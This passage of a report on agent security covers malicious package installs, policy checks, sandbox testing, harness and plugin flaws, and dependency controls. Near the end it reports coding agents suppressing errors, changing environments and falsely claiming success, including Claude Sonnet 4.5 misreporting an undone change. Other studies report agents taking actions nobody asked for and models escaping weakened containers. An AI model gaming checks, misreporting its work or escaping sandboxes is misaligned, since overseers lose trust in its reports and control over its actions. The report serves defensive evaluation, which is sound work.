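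In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 installed a malicious package from a local index in all ten runs. When the user then casually asked for a security review, the model identified the package every time. The review would help a researcher decide which keys to replace, but the package's code had already run.

An automatic vulnerability report may not reach the researcher either. The JavaScript package manager npm prints known vulnerabilities after an install. When Bagmar and Saraf had agents install 20 vulnerable package versions with npm, Opus 4.8 relayed the warning all 20 times and GPT-5.5 only once. With pip, which prints no such report, neither model mentioned a vulnerability. A harness could show these warnings directly to the user instead of relying on the agent to relay them.

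### Policy checks before other actions

Unlike the install hook, which covers one kind of command, a policy check covers every tool call, much like the command gate in Bhattarai and Vu's design. That design's guarantee holds only if every action passes through the gate and the rules are correct.

The Open Agent Passport, which Uchibeke described in 2026, applies fixed rules to each tool call before the call runs. According to Rashidi, a strict policy cut attackers' success rate in the test from 74.6% to 0%, provided that the attacker had not compromised the enforcement program. Rashidi does not report how much ordinary work the agents completed under the strict policy.

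Agent-Sentry, another system in Rashidi's survey, learns what legitimate runs look like and flags runs that differ, using a classifier, fixed rules for sensitive values and a language model for unclear cases. It stopped 94.3% of successful injections on AgentDojo and AgentDyn and let 95.1% of harmless runs through. It could do worse on exploratory research, where a group may have no earlier runs of the same analysis for it to learn from.

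A checkpoint helps only if something there actually decides whether to approve an action. In Shan's trials, for instance, an automatic approval step did not make agents more careful.

### What sandbox tests measured

A sandbox applies the same limits to legitimate and malicious code, so it doesn't have to recognise an attack, but it makes the agent somewhat slower and less convenient to use. IsolateGPT (2025) runs each of an agent's third-party apps in isolation and lets them exchange data only through defined interfaces that require permission. Rashidi reports that it prevented data theft and unwanted system changes in tests, with less than 30% overhead on most queries. Those queries are a poor guide to the overhead on a cluster, where a job may run for hours and the check at each tool call would take up little of that time.

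How well a sandbox protects depends on how it is configured. Rabin, Hostetler and colleagues (2025), in *SandboxEval*, wrote 51 small Python tests that try to read system details, change files, contact outside servers and exhaust resources, as malicious code might. They ran the tests on Dyff, a platform that evaluates AI systems and has to run code from strangers. Dyff runs each untrusted job in its own container, under an ordinary user account, with almost all network traffic blocked.

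| What the code tried | Result on Dyff |
|---|---|
| Read environment variables | Succeeded, and some values were sensitive |
| Write files | Possible only in the container's /tmp and /proc folders |
| Contact outside servers by any of eight routes | Blocked |
| Gain administrator rights or shut the system down | Blocked |

The exposed environment variables included keys and network addresses, which the platform's developers then reviewed. This matters for a research agent because programs often receive access tokens through environment variables, and the malicious torchtriton package collected those variables. Dyff's network block would still have kept such a package from sending them out, because it also stopped DNS queries, which torchtriton used to send its data.

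When the same tests were run on a researcher's laptop, every attempt to contact an outside server succeeded, and so did the attempts to shut the machine down. Dyff therefore does not protect a laptop on which an agent runs without a sandbox, even if the researcher later submits the real job to a well-protected cluster.

The tests are a useful checklist, but they don't simulate an attack by a skilled opponent. For safety, Rabin and colleagues often checked whether the code had permission to do something instead of doing it. They also did not have a model search for a way out. SandboxEscapeBench, a 2026 benchmark in Rashidi's survey, has models try to escape from containers with deliberate weaknesses, such as configuration mistakes and flaws in the operating system's core. Capable models found and exploited these weaknesses. An agent may therefore notice a configuration mistake in its container,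 though the result doesn't show that models can escape from a well-maintained one.

A sandbox can also make damage reversible. Rashidi describes one that groups an agent's actions into units it can undo. In Rashidi's own evaluation, the sandbox intercepted every high-risk command and every rollback worked. Rolling back restores files, but it can't retrieve data that has left the machine.

### How the checks fail

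Most of the tests above used attacks that the defence's own developers had chosen. Tests of rules already in use give worse results.

One study found that most lists of banned commands on GitHub were easy to bypass. A language model proposed other commands with the same effect as a banned one, and a sandbox confirmed that they worked. Such lists are nearly always incomplete because a shell offers many ways to do the same thing. None of the access-control systems in Rashidi's survey was tested this way, so their success rates may also be too optimistic.

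**The checked object can change before the agent uses it.** Suppose the harness approves a job that runs analysis.py from the group's shared folder. While the job waits in the queue overnight, a colleague's agent edits the file. The scheduler then runs code that nobody approved. The harness could prevent this by saving the file's hash at approval and checking that it still matches when the job starts, or by running a protected copy. Rashidi cites a test on 66 tasks in which three combined defences reduced the share of runs with this kind of flaw only from 12% to 8%.

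**The harness itself may have flaws.** Rashidi confirmed two in Claude Code through the US vulnerability database. Before version 1.0.111, it could run a project's code before the user had accepted the prompt asking whether to trust the project. Before version 2.0.65, a malicious repository could send out data, including the user's Anthropic key, also before the user had accepted the prompt. Anthropic has patched both. These flaws matter for the reproduction task because the agent opens a stranger's repository early on, and the trust prompt is the researcher's main chance to refuse.

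Containers have had similar flaws. A 2024 bug in runc, which many containers run on, let a malicious container reach the host's files until it was patched. At the Pwn2Own hacking contest in Berlin in May 2026, competitors demonstrated flaws in Claude Code, Codex and Cursor. The rules excluded attacks that needed an unsafe mode or only manipulated the model's output. The vendors already knew about some of the flaws in Claude Code and Codex, but the results still show that attackers could cross the harness's security boundary during ordinary use.

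Rashidi suspects that mistakes in writing policies cause at least as much real harm as failures of enforcement. The fragile command lists offer some support, since real developers wrote them, but nobody has measured such mistakes in more detailed policies.

A correct policy can also permit an action that nobody wanted. In about 7,500 runs across four coding agents, researchers measured how often the agents did things the task had not called for. Claude Code's rate was 0.0% when the prompt stated what the agent was authorised to do and 17.1% when it did not. Permissions would not necessarily have stopped these actions, because the agents may already have had the access they used. On a cluster, permission to delete temporary files could let an agent delete results that somebody still needed.

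### Plugin4Shell and the pin that nobody checked

A version pin protects a user only if something checks the installed files against it. In September 2026, the security company AIR disclosed Plugin4Shell, its name for a flaw in how Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI installed plugins. Plugins are add-ons that can contain instructions, scripts and connections to other tools.

Marketplaces review a plugin and pin it to a commit, a saved state of its repository identified by a hash. According to Trent, the four harnesses requested the pinned commit but never verified that the files they received matched it. Someone who controlled the plugin's repository could therefore supply different code, and the harness would still report a successful pinned installation. Claude Code and Codex updated plugins automatically by default, so a harmless plugin could become malicious without the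 user doing anything.

According to AIR's *Plugin4Shell*, no marketplace could fix the flaw because the missing check belonged in the harness. AIR sells scanners for such add-ons and so has an interest in the finding, but Anthropic and OpenAI both responded by fixing the flaw, in Claude Code 2.1.179 and Codex 0.146.0 respectively. Microsoft had not released a fix for Copilot when AIR published its findings, and Google retired Gemini CLI instead of patching it. AIR built working demonstrations, but these are not evidence that criminals used the flaw.

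pip's hash checking does not have this weakness, because pip checks the files it actually receives. Some plugins lack even a pin. Red Hat (2026) warns that an installation can fetch whatever is on a repository's default branch at that moment, with no version pin or hash, and that every part of a plugin runs with the user's full permissions. A research group could therefore lock all its Python packages and still have unrecorded, unverified code inside the agent itself. Its records should include the versions of the harness and its plugins.

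### Dependency controls

Some controls keep malicious code out, while others make it possible to rebuild an environment later. People often credit a single control with both.

| Control | Does it keep malicious code out? | Does it allow a rebuild? |
|---|---|---|
| Lockfile with hashes | Yes, if the code appeared after someone made the lockfile | Yes, while the files remain available |
| Waiting period for new releases | Yes, if someone else finds the malware in time | No |
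| Internal mirror | Only if someone screens or delays what it offers | Yes, if it keeps old files |
| Container image | No, although a container can limit the harm | Yes, if the group archives the image itself |
| Record of what ran | No | Only together with the files |

A lockfile preserves whatever someone put in it, including malware. Bagmar and Saraf point out that pinned hashes don't establish whether the package's name, source or version is what the user intended. The security benefit therefore depends on when someone made the lockfile and what they checked first. For a reproduction, the best choice is the original project's lockfile, if it has one. If the project has only a manifest, the agent has to choose versions at the time of the reproduction, and the install check has to run before the new lockfile is created.

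A waiting period that blocks package versions released in the last three days would rarely interfere with a reproduction, because the versions used in a published analysis are usually months or years old. It would have stopped both LiteLLM attacks, but it doesn't protect against a false index, where an attacker can invent the release dates.

**An internal mirror** is a university-run server that keeps copies of public packages. Trent recommends sending installations through such a server or limiting them to an approved list. A mirror that copies everything immediately will copy malware too, so it protects users only if packages are delayed or approved first. A mirror can also help prevent data leaks, because if agents can get all their packages from it, they no longer need access to PyPI and administrators can close more of the network. The drawback is the work of approving the obscure packages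 that reproductions often need.

An archived container image can rerun an analysis after PyPI has deleted a package, but it will also rerun any malicious package it contains. Containers also provide less protection than people tend to assume. Rabin and colleagues cite an industry survey in which 76% of Docker containers ran with elevated privileges.

**Recorded provenance** helps only after the fact, when a group needs to find results that a bad release may have affected. Gaps in the record are hard to see. In one test by Kumar and colleagues, their claim-tracking system reported no missed claims however many dependencies were missing, while the true share of missed claims equalled the share of missing dependencies. A report of no missed claims from such a system is therefore weak evidence that none were missed, unless the harness records installations automatically.

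Extra entries also did harm. When the researchers added false links amounting to 10% of the total, 23.4% of the invalid statements in simulated manuscripts stayed unmarked, because a false link can make a claim appear to have other support. An agent that lists every package it might have used, to be safe, would not produce a better record than one that lists only the packages that ran.

No published experiment appears to compare these controls on the same research task. The evidence for them comes mainly from applying them to past incidents and from how the package managers work.

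### Safeguards in published research agents

Some research agents have safeguards much like the ones above, but the papers about them mostly test whether the agents produce good research.

*Closing the empirical loop* (Wehr, Rideaux and colleagues, 2025) describes the most thorough package check. The system ran three psychology studies with data from 288 online participants, using models such as Claude 4 Sonnet, o1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. It wrote an average of 7,696 lines of code per study, and analysis ran for more than eight hours at a time. Before installing a package, the system checks lists of allowed and banned packages, looks for misspelled names, and examines the package's popularity, publisher, description and release history. It repeats these checks for every dependency, which Bagmar and Saraf's hook does not do. It also limits running time and storage, screens the models' replies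 for unexpected code or web addresses, and logs its activity.

Wehr and colleagues report tests only of other parts of the system. They removed the agents that review methods, analysis, figures and writing, one stage at a time, and reran a study three times after each removal. When they removed the review of methods, analysis or writing, one of the three runs failed completely. Removing literature retrieval led to an average of six invented references, compared with none when it was in place. These results support using the reviewers and the retrieval system, but they don't show how many malicious packages the package check would catch or how many legitimate ones it would block.

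The package check installs packages into virtual environments, which keep each project's packages separate but, like pip's build environment, do not confine code. A malicious package can therefore still read the user's files. A compromised release of a well-known package could also pass the popularity and publisher tests.

Kumar and colleagues' system, AutoResearch, runs generated code in a sandbox and uses errors to repair it. Their experiments measure whether programs run, whether citations are valid and whether the tracking system updates claims correctly. In *AIM* (Choi, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues, 2026), an auditor model examines each experiment after the code has run and been scored. The auditor looks for trivial results, code that doesn't match the task or the research idea, and attempts to exploit the scoring program.

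| System | Safeguard described | What the experiments measured |
|---|---|---|
| Wehr and colleagues | Package checks for every dependency, virtual environments, time limits, logs | Loss of quality without reviewers or literature retrieval |
| AutoResearch | Sandboxed execution, repair after errors, tracking of claims | Working programs, valid citations, correct updating of claims |
| AIM | Audit of results after execution | Scores on ten optimization and model-development tasks |

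The untested safeguards may work well, but a computing centre deciding whether to allow one of these systems would need to test them itself, for instance by running Rabin and colleagues' suite on the sandbox and Bagmar and Saraf's scenarios on the package check.

### When code runs without error

Malicious code and incorrect analyses can both run successfully. Research agents nevertheless commonly treat a successful run as a sign that the work is correct.

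Malware is usually most effective when the user's program still works. In one of Bagmar and Saraf's scenarios, the agent had to verify its setup by importing the project's main module. That import ran the malicious package, which sent the names of the machine's environment variables to a test server.

A wrong analysis can run as smoothly as a correct one. Kumar and colleagues replayed a variance calculation that ran both before and after it was corrected, and only the numbers differed. Their system therefore separates scientific validity, which it does not certify, from what a program can check: that a file is intact, that the code ran, and that it produced the recorded result.

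An agent can also make a failing run look successful. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, reviewed 16,586 problem reports for coding models and tools and confirmed 547 safety failures in ordinary use. They rated 326 of them as high or critical severity. More than 65% arose during bug fixing or setup and configuration, which also make up much of the work of reproducing research. When agents could not finish a task, they often changed the environment, suppressed errors or claimed success without evidence instead of stopping. In one report, Claude Sonnet 4.5 said it had undone an unauthorised change to a configuration file, but the change was still there.

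Users wrote these reports because something had gone wrong, so the figures do not measure how often agents fail. The reports still show why an agent's claim that a job succeeded is weak evidence. The harness can record the exit status, error messages and changed files itself.

Those records still don't establish that the result is right. An auditor like AIM's could check whether the code follows the paper's method, but it works after execution, when a malicious package could already have done harm, so the security check has to come before the code runs. Checking the science requires the output and something independent to compare it with, such as a small case whose correct answer the researcher already knows.
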